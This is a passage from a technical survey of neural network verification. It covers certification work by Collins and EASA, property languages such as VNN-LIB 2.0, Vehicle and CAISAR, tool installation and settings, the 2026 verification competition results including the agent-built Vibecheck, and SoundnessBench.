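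The competition also leaves out much of the work the Maynooth team faced. Collins had already chosen the requirements and written them as inequalities, so the tool developers received finished files.

### A larger network from the same company

Another Collins benchmark, in the competition's extended track, contains a much larger network, with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million inputs, roughly the number of values in a 640×640 colour image. The organizers' overview does not give the network's purpose.

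The network has residual connections, max pooling, leaky ReLUs and a squaring operation. A leaky ReLU has a gentle slope where an ordinary ReLU is flat, so it is still piecewise linear. Squaring is the only operation in the overview's list that is not piecewise linear.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v each refuted all six properties, with an average time limit of one hour. The tools can therefore read this network and find faults in it. But since all six properties were false, the results give no evidence that any tool could prove a true one.

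NNV found only two of the six counterexamples, possibly because of how it searches. Its developers say it runs the network on a fixed number of samples, whereas its Python successor, n2v, uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to a violation. This guidance probably matters much more with over a million inputs than it did on the bearing estimator, where NNV found every counterexample.

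The VGGNet16 results show that a large number of parameters doesn't by itself make proofs infeasible. A fairer test of the Collins network would include properties that are probably true and gradually increase the number of inputs allowed to vary.

### What EASA and Collins concluded

Collins also studied the bearing estimator with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. In April 2023 they published the report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Formal methods are mathematical techniques for checking software and hardware, and include neural network verification. "Learning assurance" is EASA's term for showing that a system's data, training and trained model are sound enough for its intended use.

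The project used statistical methods to check the quality of the data and formal methods to check stability, robustness and monotonicity. In its summary of the report, EASA concludes that formal methods can help meet several key objectives in its guidance for Level 1 and 2 applications, which assist people or work alongside them, but that the tools need to become more scalable and more widely applicable. The report doesn't recommend any particular tool.

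EASA's announcement describes some formal methods as an efficient "means of compliance", a way for a manufacturer to show that it has met a certification objective. Cofer more cautiously calls them an "anticipated" means of compliance. Neither description is an approval of a particular verifier, or of a network that has passed its checks.

The findings fed into MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to EASA, the project sought concrete means of compliance for representative data, generalization and robustness. Its three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, ACAS Xu and visual inspection during maintenance. Speech and images usually involve far more inputs than the five in ACAS Xu, so the speech and inspection cases tested the methods on the kind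 of problem where ForMuLA had found them weakest.

Cofer's proposals for the first certified uses of neural networks don't always require a proof. If a failure would have only minor consequences, he suggests testing the network as a black box and documenting its data, basic architecture and intended operating conditions. A simple network could be used in even the most critical systems, but its manufacturer would have to justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. Cofer would accept formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing for this.

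By "simple" he means a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a known range, and he excludes images. Under this proposal, an estimator that only helps plan maintenance on the ground might need no proof. An estimator that informed pilots could face stricter requirements, and it might not count as simple because it has 400 to 800 inputs.

Cofer lists α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet among the possible tools, alongside methods that work during flight. A monitor can detect inputs unlike the training data, and a system can switch to a conventional backup if the network's plan looks unsafe. These in-flight methods can limit the harm when the network is wrong, but they don't prove that it is correct.

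A proof about the trained network also covers only part of the certification process. AS6983, the industry standard that Cofer outlines, treats implementing the network in the aircraft's software as a separate stage. The manufacturer must show that this implementation preserves the trained model's properties and meets its requirements on the actual hardware.

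## VNN-LIB, Vehicle and CAISAR: writing down what should be proved

Before a verifier can run, someone has to write the requirement in a file. Competition teams receive these files ready-made, but the Maynooth team had to write its own query, and the version on its slides mixes two scales. Such a mistake can do more harm than an unsupported layer, because the verifier returns an answer about the wrong property instead of an error.

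### A robustness query in VNN-LIB 1.0

Take a classifier with two inputs and three labels. It assigns label 0 to the input (0.5, 0.3), and the user wants to prove that it still does so when each input changes by up to 0.1:

for all x: |x₀ − 0.5| ≤ 0.1 and |x₁ − 0.3| ≤ 0.1 implies y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂.

VNN-LIB 1.0 has no "for all". A file can only ask whether some input satisfies a list of conditions, so the user has to negate the property by hand and describe a counterexample. The core of the file is:

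```
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

The operator comes first, so the second line means X_0 ≤ 0.6. The first four lines state the input conditions unchanged, and the last negates the output condition. If the verifier returns "unsat", the classifier is robust.

The "and" in the property has to become "or" in the file, which is easy to miss. Suppose some input in the region produces the scores 1, 2 and 0 for labels 0, 1 and 2. The classifier then chooses label 1, so the property is false. With "and" in the last line of the file, the verifier would look for an input where both wrong labels score at least as high as label 0. This input does not qualify, so the verifier could return "unsat" even though the property is false.

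Users may not realise that they need to negate the property. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes files that list the safe outputs, whereas the competition's rules treat every file as describing a counterexample. The paper's example is a cruise control network whose suggested acceleration must lie between −3 and 1. If a user copied these limits into a file unchanged, a competition tool would search for an input with an acceptable acceleration, probably find one at once and return "sat", which normally means that the property is false.

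The same example contains a second mistake. The equation gives the limits as −3 and 1, but the explanation below it gives them as −1 and 3. Both versions are valid properties, so no verifier could detect the mistake.

Files for images are also very long, because every input needs its own bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of a robustness query for a network with 792 inputs and ten labels. At one bound per line, its input bounds take up 1,584 lines, and the whole file has a couple of thousand. For VGGNet16, the input bounds would take more than 300,000 lines. In practice, scripts write these files, and hardly anyone could check one by reading it.

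Even the numbering of the pixels can cause errors. Demarchi and colleagues allow each pixel to be identified by a single number and say that the numbers run along each row in turn (row-major order), but their formula counts down each column. In a 28×28 picture, counting from 0, the second pixel of the first row is number 1 according to the text and number 28 according to the formula. A user who followed the formula with a tool that counts along rows would check robustness around a picture flipped across its main diagonal.

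### No fixed meaning for the query or the network

These ambiguities were possible because VNN-LIB 1.0 has no formal syntax to define which files are valid and no formal semantics to define what they mean. Roy and colleagues report that developers implemented incompatible variants as a result. Without a fixed meaning for queries, nobody can prove that a verifier interprets them correctly or that a script writes them correctly.

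Small differences between variants can change a verifier's answer. The negation of "y is at most 1500" is "y is greater than 1500", which needs a strict inequality. Agate did not support strict inequalities when it entered the 2026 competition. If the user writes "at least 1500" instead, an output of exactly 1500 counts as a counterexample, even though the property allows it.

The query also depends on the network's ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution in one sentence, as an operator that takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For some other operators it refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch.

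That sentence leaves out, for instance, whether to reverse the filter first, as the usual mathematical definition of convolution does. Applied to the values 3 and 4, the filter (1, 2) gives 11 without reversal and 10 with it. By convention, machine learning libraries don't reverse the filter, so the omission rarely causes trouble, but a formal proof needs an explicit definition.

To limit the problem, the 2023 description of VNN-LIB supported only 21 ONNX operators, whose meaning its designers considered well understood. It left out residual and recurrent networks, although the competition already used residual ones. In 2024 a working group began to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but by May 2026 it had announced no release date.

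Cordeiro and colleagues list two further gaps. A VNN-LIB 1.0 query can refer to only one network, and only to its inputs and outputs, so it can't compare two networks or constrain a hidden neuron. It also can't refer to a dataset, so a claim about 10,000 test pictures needs 10,000 sets of bounds. Only the script that produced those bounds records which pictures they came from.

### Moving part of the property into the network

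When the property language is too weak, benchmark creators often add operations to the network until a simple property is enough. Ladner and colleagues reproduce an example about a controller that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its creators had approximated the controller by several linear functions and wanted to check how closely it followed them. With one input and invented numbers, such a property could be

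0.5x + 0.1 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.3.

The limits depend on the input, which the format did not support. The creators therefore added a skip connection, which carries the input past the other layers to the output, and a linear layer that combines the two. In the example, the new output is

g(x) = f(x) − 0.5x,

and the property becomes 0.1 ≤ g(x) ≤ 0.3. This rewrite is exact, but the network now has a skip connection, which some verifiers don't accept. A limit of the property language has become a demand on the verifier's support for architectures.

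The power-flow networks needed a larger change. VNN-LIB lacks the sines and cosines in the grid's physical limits, so the networks include a second part that calculates how badly each limit is violated. The property then only has to require that these violations are small. A verifier for ReLU networks could handle the part that predicts the grid's state, but not the combined network.

A richer language would keep the predictor in its own file and make clear that the difficulty comes from the requirement, though the sines would be no easier to bound. Without that separation, someone who counts supported activations from the benchmark files alone would wrongly conclude that the verifier needs sine and cosine because of the network's design.

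The third workaround, for properties that compare two inputs, is to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then can't reuse results from one copy when analysing the other, and that the user verifies a different file from the one that will be deployed.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on 14 December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), and Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in May 2026. They had to give queries an exact meaning even though ONNX has no exact meaning itself and keeps changing.

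VNN-LIB 2.0 defines its queries in terms of a "network theory", without referring to any particular version of ONNX. A network theory lists everything a network format must supply before a query about it can have a meaning, including the types of number the format allows, a way to name the outputs of operations inside a network, the function that each network computes, and the rules for arithmetic and comparison. If ONNX adds a new type of number, its network theory changes but VNN-LIB stays the same.

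Given the networks M, the meaning of a query is then the question

does some input X make every assertion true?

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to make sure that its parts fit together. The definition doesn't supply the missing semantics of ONNX, though. Until someone specifies what function each ONNX operator computes, any proof that a verifier is correct has to make assumptions about those functions.

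The new version can express a requirement that the Collins benchmark checks only in a weaker form. Suppose a network estimates a part's remaining life from two readings, the first of which rises with wear. The estimate should never rise when only that reading increases. A counterexample consists of two inputs, so the query declares the network twice:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
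  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> V[0] Y[0]))
```

A full query would also state the version and bound the readings. With these assertions, the verifier searches for two inputs where U shows at least as much wear as X and the other reading is the same, but the estimate for U is higher. This query would detect the rise from 80 to 90 hours in the earlier example, which the benchmark's property missed.

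The line with "equal-to" means that both names refer to the same model, so the verifier can reuse bounds. A similar declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect such sharing to make verification much more efficient, but give no measurements.

The numbers in square brackets are sizes, and the word "real" is a type. A type checker can therefore reject a query that mentions X[2], because X has only the elements X[0] and X[1]. It also rejects comparisons between numbers of different types. A user who writes "real" allows the verifier to ignore rounding in the deployed network. If the user writes "float32" instead, the query is about the rounded numbers.

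A query can also constrain values inside the network, for example in an attention layer, but the user has to give the value's name in the ONNX file. Inputs and outputs do not need matching names because the verifier pairs them by order. Ordinary queries therefore usually still work after the network is exported again, but a query that refers to a hidden layer could break if that name changes.

Several of the old problems remain. The user has to negate the property by hand, because queries have no "for all". Each assertion about an input has to name a single element, so the list of bounds for a picture is as long as before. There is also no link to a dataset. The taxiing property no longer needs its skip connection, but the only arithmetic is addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the power-flow constraints would still need their sines built into the network.

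### Adoption in the 2026 competition

Every benchmark in the competition's main track came in both versions of VNN-LIB. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools could handle most of the 2.0 files and fell back on the 1.0 files when they met constructs they didn't support. Because this fallback was always available, the track's results are weak evidence of how well the tools handle the new features.

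Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 50 instances each, were provided only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, they cover nonlinear conditions on a cruise control system, pairs of collision avoidance networks with the same structure, monotonicity, and a network with several kinds of input. Six tools settled at least one of these instances: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and CORA. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled any in the benchmark with several kinds of input. Tools could prove properties of paired networks, but all 50 monotonicity properties were false, so the monotonicity benchmark tested only the search for counterexamples.

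The organizers aim to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 next year. To ease the change, the standard comes with a parser and type checker, so developers no longer have to write their own. It also defines a command for listing the features a verifier supports, so a developer can adopt the new format before adding support for several networks or hidden layers.

### The same property in Vehicle

VNN-LIB 2.0 is still a language for exchanging queries between programs. Vehicle and CAISAR are higher-level languages in which users state the property itself and a compiler generates the queries.

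In Vehicle, robustness around one picture can look like this, with the type declarations left out:

```
small d     = forall r c . -epsilon <= d ! r ! c <= epsilon
valid p     = forall r c . 0 <= p ! r ! c <= 1
chooses k p = forall j . j != k => classify p ! k > classify p ! j

stable picture label = forall d .
  small d and valid (picture + d) => chooses label (picture + d)
```

The exclamation mark selects an element, so "d ! r ! c" is the change to the pixel in row r and column c. Under the last definition, the network must still choose the given label for every change d that is small and produces a valid picture. The definition contains "for all" and needs no negation. Its length doesn't depend on the size of the picture or the number of labels.

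The "valid" condition rules out impossible pixel values, which someone writing a script could easily forget to do. If a pixel has the value 0.95 and ε is 0.1, the permitted range is 0.85 to 1, not 0.85 to 1.05, because no pixel can be brighter than 1.

The user then gives the network, the pictures, the labels and ε in a single command, and can try a different ε by changing one number. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* shows a command that turns a property and a set of digit pictures into a folder of queries for Marabou.

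One property may become many queries, especially if the verifier doesn't accept "or". With ten labels, Vehicle might need nine queries per picture, one for each wrong label, and the property holds only if all nine return "unsat". Vehicle tracks how the queries relate to the original property and combines their results into a final answer. It also converts any counterexample back into the user's terms.

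### The same property in CAISAR

CAISAR builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. The corresponding definition is:

```
predicate stable (m: model) (eps: t)
    (picture: FeatureVector.t) (label: Label.t) =
  forall p: FeatureVector.t.
    has_length p (length picture) ->
    FeatureVector.valid pixel_range p ->
    bounded_by_epsilon (p - picture) eps ->
    advises label_range m p label
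```

Here p is the changed picture, and each arrow means "implies". The main difference is the "has_length" line. CAISAR's type for a picture doesn't include its size, so the user has to require that both pictures have the same number of values. In Vehicle the size is part of the type, and the type checker rejects a mismatch before any verifier runs.

| | Vehicle | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the picture | checked as part of its type | stated by the user as a condition |
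| Negation and translation into queries | automatic | automatic |
| Link to a dataset | yes | yes |
| Choice of verifiers | few, and they can't work together | many |
| Use in a proof about a larger program | yes, through Agda | no |
| Use of the same property in training | yes | no |

The last row describes something that would have helped the Maynooth team, who wrote their property once for training and again for DNNV. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that the training and verification versions of a property can differ, even for simple robustness. Vehicle can produce both versions from the same text.

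CAISAR works with more tools, and it isn't limited to neural networks. *CAISAR* (2022) uses a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, as its example. CAISAR can also automate some of the workarounds described above. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), it can add part of a property to the network's graph of operations, much as the benchmark creators did by hand.

Cordeiro and colleagues print a Vehicle example that shows what such checks can catch. It defines a function called "robust", which takes the label and then the picture, but later calls "robustAround" with the picture first. Unless another part of the file defines "robustAround", Vehicle would reject the code before running a verifier. But neither language could have caught the slip in the cruise control example, because −3 to 1 and −1 to 3 are both well-formed ranges.

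### The embedding gap

Requirements usually concern speeds, distances or switches, but a verifier works only with lists of numbers that other software has prepared for the network. *Vehicle* (Daggitt and Kokke, 2024) calls this difference the embedding gap.

Suppose a cruise control network must not accelerate hard when the car's speed v is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Speeds range from 0 to 50, and the software rescales them before they reach the network:

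x = (v − 25)/25.

The query should therefore use the range −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.6. If the user writes 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 instead, the query covers speeds from 25 to 275 metres per second and misses every speed in the requirement. The verifier may prove this property, and its output would not reveal the mistake. The query on the Maynooth slides has the same kind of problem.

In Vehicle, the user can include the rescaling in the specification and write the requirement in metres per second. The compiler then calculates the range for x. Cordeiro and colleagues know of no other language that supports this.

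The safety argument has three steps. The verifier proves a property of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. The user then has to prove that this property implies the corresponding property in physical units, and that the physical property makes the whole program safe. For the last step, Vehicle can export the verified property to Agda, where the user can combine it with, for example, a proof about how a car moves.

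Rescaling is the simplest case because each speed corresponds to exactly one number. A yes-or-no switch is harder. If the software encodes it as 0 or 1, users can write "x = 0 or x = 1" in the query, but ten such switches have 1,024 combinations. Most users write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A proof over this wider range still covers both settings, but the verifier may return a counterexample at x = 0.97, which is neither setting.

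### Which pictures should the property cover?

For images, the property is hard to define as well as to translate. It should cover the inputs the network will receive in use, which researchers call the data manifold, but nobody has a precise definition of that set for images. A verifier may therefore give an exact proof of a property that covers the wrong inputs.

The objection is weak for controllers with a few physical inputs. One competition benchmark, cersyve, covers the entire bounded state space of control systems with two to six state variables, so its creators did not have to decide which states were realistic.

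For images, people usually approximate the manifold by small regions around known pictures. These regions exclude some realistic pictures and include unrealistic ones. Moving a black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes some pixels by the full 255 brightness steps, so the shifted picture lies far outside a region that lets each pixel change by at most 8. The same region contains countless speckled pictures that no camera would produce. Such regions make most sense when the concern is an attacker who can alter each pixel slightly, because they then describe what the attacker can do.

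Another approach is to start from a physical cause. The MetaRoom benchmark uses indoor scenes scanned as dense clouds of points, from which a camera's view can be calculated at any position. For each pixel, the benchmark gives the lowest and highest value reached as the camera moves slightly. This range has a clear meaning, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The query also lets all 5,376 values vary independently, although in reality they all depend on a single movement.

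A generative model, which produces pictures from a few numbers, avoids that last problem. Marabou's developers used one for the benchmark of distorted digits, so the verifier checks only pictures that the model can produce. However, the proof doesn't cover pictures outside the model's range, such as a kind of handwriting it never learned to produce. Which pictures are covered therefore depends on the model's training data.

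The sentence benchmark applies a similar idea to text, without a generator in the network. The box for each sentence is made by rewording the sentence, converting the rewordings to lists of 30 numbers, and taking the smallest box that contains them all. That box may not contain other rewordings, and most of its points probably don't correspond to any sentence.

A specification can also cover all inputs, which avoids having to choose a set of realistic ones. Cordeiro and colleagues mention confidence-based robustness, which requires a network to keep its label under small changes to the input wherever it is confident, but allows the label to change near the boundary between two labels. This covers every realistic picture without defining what one is, but it also covers pure noise, so a network could fail because of a confident answer to a picture that no camera will ever take. The check also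 involves two copies of the network over the whole input space, which makes it much harder than checking the neighbourhood of one picture.

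## SuperSimple, n2v and Vibecheck: running a verifier without expert help and trusting its answer

Once the property is in a file, the user still has to install a verifier, obtain any licences it needs, choose its settings and decide whether to believe its answer. Nobody appears to have published a survey of people who use neural network verifiers, or interviews with them, so the evidence comes from individual cases such as the Maynooth robot, from the tools' documentation and from the 2026 competition, especially three of its entrants. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier, n2v is a Python successor to a tool that needs Matlab, and Vibecheck is mostly the work of an AI coding agent.

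### Installation and licences

Competition teams must submit scripts that install their tool without manual steps and acquire any licences. In 2026 the organizers published the platform that runs these submissions, so anyone with a suitable server can repeat the process in a Docker container. That is a better starting point than the outdated packages the Maynooth team struggled with. But the scripts are meant for the competition, and α,β-CROWN's developers tell users to use its main version for anything except reproducing the competition results.

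Auto-Verify installs, configures and runs several verifiers through one interface. According to ADA Research's *Getting Started*, the user first sets up Miniconda, which avoids many version conflicts by keeping each tool's packages separate. The user can then install a verifier with a single command, such as "auto-verify install nnenum". Auto-Verify doesn't work on macOS or Windows, and it supports no environment manager other than Miniconda. Even the larger but related Anaconda sometimes fails where Miniconda works.

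An installer can't supply a licence. According to the developers' descriptions in the competition report, the 2026 entrants have these requirements:

| Licence | Tools |
|---|---|
| None | n2v, SuperSimple, SobolBox, Agate |
| Gurobi, optional or only for some tasks | α,β-CROWN, ACT, nnenum |
| Gurobi | Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright |
| Matlab | NNV, CORA |
| CEA licence, free for academic research | PyRAT |

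The organizers' summary lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, so their Gurobi requirement may also be partial. Even so, the top seven tools all use licensed software for at least some tasks, and n2v, in eighth place, is the highest-ranked tool that needs none. Even researchers can struggle to get a licence. For example, a vendor refused GenBaB's developers one for VeriNet. PyRAT is also closed source, so outsiders can't inspect the code behind its proofs.

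Most tools benefit from a graphics processor too. The organizers offered machines of equal cost, and ten of the thirteen teams chose one with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The other three used a machine with 64 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory, which is also far more than an ordinary laptop has.

AI agents may soon take over some of the setup. *FM Meets AI* introduces instructions and tools that let agents such as Claude Code find a formal-methods program, select a property, run the program in an isolated environment and interpret the result. The work concerns formal-methods tools in general and checks ordinary code, so it is only indirect evidence about neural network verifiers. But it starts from a similar problem, which is that most developers have lacked the expertise to set up formal-methods tools and run them correctly.

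### Choosing the settings

A configuration file for α,β-CROWN gives an idea of the decisions involved. Alberti, in *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files*, added one to CAISAR for the ACAS Xu networks. Its main settings are:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Initial attempt without splitting | off | the tool goes straight to branch and bound |
| Batch size | 1,000 | number of sub-problems on the graphics processor at once |
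| Bound method | CROWN | fast bounds |
| Rounds of adjustment for α and β | 10 each | more rounds tighten the bounds but take longer |
| Shared slopes | on | less computation, slightly looser bounds |

These values suit small networks with five inputs. For a large image classifier, a batch of 1,000 sub-problems could exceed the graphics card's memory, while a much smaller batch would leave the card partly idle on ACAS Xu. A poor choice of settings often produces only a time-out, which looks the same as one caused by a property that is too hard for the tool. The user then doesn't know whether to change the settings, the network or the property.

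Competition teams choose the settings for their own tools. NNV's team, for example, chose a method for each benchmark based on the size of its network and input. The organizers aim to reduce tuning in future competitions.

NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool works without tuning on the competition's wide range of benchmarks. It settled 2,637 instances in 2026, 83% as many as α,β-CROWN, which suggests that a user can get good results without adjusting anything. But the developers had seen most of the benchmarks in earlier years, so the default settings may already suit these benchmarks.

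A program can also find the settings through automatic algorithm configuration, which runs the verifier on sample problems with many combinations of settings and keeps those that perform best. In 2022, König, van Rijn and Hoos applied this to MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers that turn the question into a mixed-integer program, in which a variable limited to 0 or 1 records whether each uncertain ReLU is active. They built a portfolio of solver configurations for each verifier, which reduced processor time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus.

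Kaulen and Hoos extended this research to α,β-CROWN in *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026), cited in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). The gains on MIPVerify and Venus may not carry over, because α,β-CROWN spends most of its time on bound propagation rather than in a mixed-integer solver. Automatic configuration also requires a set of sample problems and the time to run them repeatedly. That makes sense for someone who will verify thousands of similar properties, but much less for someone with one network and one requirement.

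Better teaching material can help too. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial that introduces α,β-CROWN to control engineers. It reduces the tool's task to one form:

F(x) > 0 for all x in a box B,

where F can combine any functions the tool supports. The upper limit on the robot's first output fits this form directly, with F(x) = c₁ + δ − N₁(x).

### SuperSimple: attacks and bounds without splitting

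Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly to indicate what verification performance non-experts can get without specialised tools or large computers. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If that fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, using the auto_LiRPA library. It returns "unsat" if the bounds prove the property and "unknown" if they don't.

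| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Proofs | 544 | 1,982 |
| Total, out of 3,373 | 1,551 (46%) | 3,164 (94%) |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. A simple tool can therefore be useful for finding faults in a network, but proving there are none usually requires more elaborate methods.

The total of 46% depends heavily on the small sentence classifier, which accounts for 823 of SuperSimple's 1,551 answers. Across the other benchmarks, SuperSimple settled 32% of the instances and α,β-CROWN settled 91%. But several benchmarks exclude images that basic CROWN could verify, so these results understate what SuperSimple can do on an ordinary set of images.

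On some networks, the more elaborate tools settle only a few more instances than SuperSimple. SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 instances for a set of malware classifiers, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of fully connected image classifiers, it settled 147, while the best tools settled 152. Kaulen suggests that benchmarks like these are now too easy to reveal differences between modern verifiers.

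SuperSimple's simplicity didn't prevent every compatibility problem. The tool settled none of the 62 instances for the Collins bearing estimator, while seven other tools settled all of them. It probably failed to process the files or a layer. Weak bounds are a less likely explanation, because even SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples, and SuperSimple's attack should have found at least some.

SuperSimple's results also can't show how well a non-expert would do, because Kaulen is a verification researcher and one of the competition's organizers, and the benchmarks came with finished network and property files.

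### n2v: NNV without Matlab

NNV's developers rewrote it in Python as n2v, with direct support for the machine learning library PyTorch, so that more people would use it. n2v keeps NNV's star sets and also offers simpler set representations and statistical guarantees. It solves its linear programs with HiGHS, an open-source solver, so users need neither Matlab nor Gurobi.

In its first competition, n2v settled 1,677 instances, compared with 1,991 for NNV.

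| | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|
| All counterexamples | 963 | 1,045 |
| All proofs | 1,028 | 632 |
| Proofs: ACAS Xu | 130 | 80 |
| Proofs: malware classifiers | 119 | 40 |
| Proofs: 100-category residual networks | 93 | 0 |
| Proofs: distorted digits | 49 | 64 |
| Proofs: fully connected image classifiers | 0 | 19 |

n2v found more counterexamples, probably because it searches by gradient while NNV only samples. It proved far fewer properties overall, although it was ahead on two of the benchmarks in the table. The results don't separate the effects of a new implementation from those of different settings, but a user who switches from NNV to avoid the licence currently loses many proofs.

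n2v makes most sense for someone who wants star sets or statistical guarantees without a Matlab licence. Its use of Python and PyTorch doesn't by itself make it the easiest choice, because α,β-CROWN is also built on PyTorch, needs Gurobi only for certain benchmarks and proved more than three times as many properties.

### Vibecheck: a verifier in two months

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI model writes the code. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, star sets, mixed-integer programming and adjustable ReLU slopes like those in α-CROWN. It also has a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors, which its developers describe as "maybe new".

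Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organizers penalized none of its answers. Wehbe and Bak, with a third developer, also entered nnenum, which Bak had published in 2021. It settled 1,378 instances. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since nnenum ran without a graphics processor, but Vibecheck also handles many networks that nnenum can't read.

α,β-CROWN, by contrast, rests on a series of papers that began in 2018, and its competition entry lists five universities. Vibecheck shows that two people with a coding agent can now reach almost the same level in months. This lowers the cost of implementing known methods more clearly than the cost of inventing them, because most of Vibecheck's techniques were already published.

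Vibecheck was also developed under favourable conditions. Bak had written a verifier before, helps organize the competition and has proposed several of its benchmarks. Those benchmarks offer thousands of test cases, and an agent can check any counterexample by running the network. It can also compare its proofs with other tools' published results after each change to the code. Someone without Bak's experience might not notice a subtle mistake in a bounding method, and there would be fewer tests for checking a verifier for an entirely new kind of network. The competition results can't show how well Vibecheck works on networks unlike those in the benchmarks.

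Easier programming could still reduce the restrictions that come only from engineering. A user whose network contains a PReLU or a transposed convolution could have an agent add the missing rule to an open-source verifier instead of redesigning the network. However, a wrong rule may produce a false proof instead of an error message.

### Penalized answers in 2026

The organizers penalized answers from eight of the thirteen tools in the main track.

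| Tool | Correct answers | Penalized answers | Where the penalties occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | – |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | sentence classifier (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | – |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 3-SAT formulas |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | – |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
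| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 3-SAT formulas |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | sentence classifier (54), three other benchmarks (4) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | road-image generators |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | most benchmarks |

Agate's number makes the tool look worse than it is. David Shriver, who led the work on DNNV, submitted an early version, and a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. He has since fixed the bug.

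NeuralSAT correctly solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence instances but scored zero on that benchmark, because each wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 penalized cases, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

These counts combine false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or failed the organizers' check. A user can easily detect a bad counterexample, but not a false proof.

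Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the organizers changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the conditions in the property file by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. One tool could therefore correctly prove that no input in the stated region breaks the property, while another earned points for an input slightly outside the region.

Under the new rule, the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. The organizers then run the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and check the output. Suppose that a counterexample needs an output of at least 1:

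- If the computed output is 1.00001, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that answered "unsat" is penalized.
- If it is 0.99995, it misses by less than the tolerance of 0.0001. The tool still receives full points, but the result can't be used against a tool that answered "unsat".
- If it is 0.99, the counterexample is wrong.

Two contradictory answers can therefore both still earn points when the output is very close to the limit, but a near miss can no longer count as evidence against a sound verifier.

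The stricter input check may explain some of the penalties. Each sentence instance is a box in 30 dimensions, and an attack often ends at the edge of the box. If a tool rounds the edge to fewer digits, its counterexample can fall just outside the box. That would be a much less serious fault than 86 false proofs, but the published totals don't show which happened. The 3-SAT networks are also sensitive to small errors, because only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 can count as a solution.

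A low number of penalties doesn't prove that a tool is sound. SobolBox received credit for 204 "unsat" answers, none of which is a proof. On the road-image generators it received credit for nine, one more than any actual verifier proved. The organizers could penalize it only in the two cases where another tool had a valid counterexample.

ACT's penalties on the distorted digits are troubling because it may have answered "unsat" almost every time. That benchmark has 64 true properties and 8 false ones. ACT received credit for all the true ones and for one counterexample, and was penalized on the other seven false ones. If it answered "unsat" on those seven, it did so on 71 of the 72 instances, which would add to the doubt about its perfect score on the vision transformers.

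### SoundnessBench: counterexamples that attacks miss

A score like this has been wrong before. In 2023 Marabou's team reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used this case to argue for tests whose correct answers are known in advance.

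Using networks with known faults isn't enough, because most verifiers begin with an attack. If the attack finds the fault, the verifier reports it and never runs the code that produces proofs. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks with faults that attacks usually miss.

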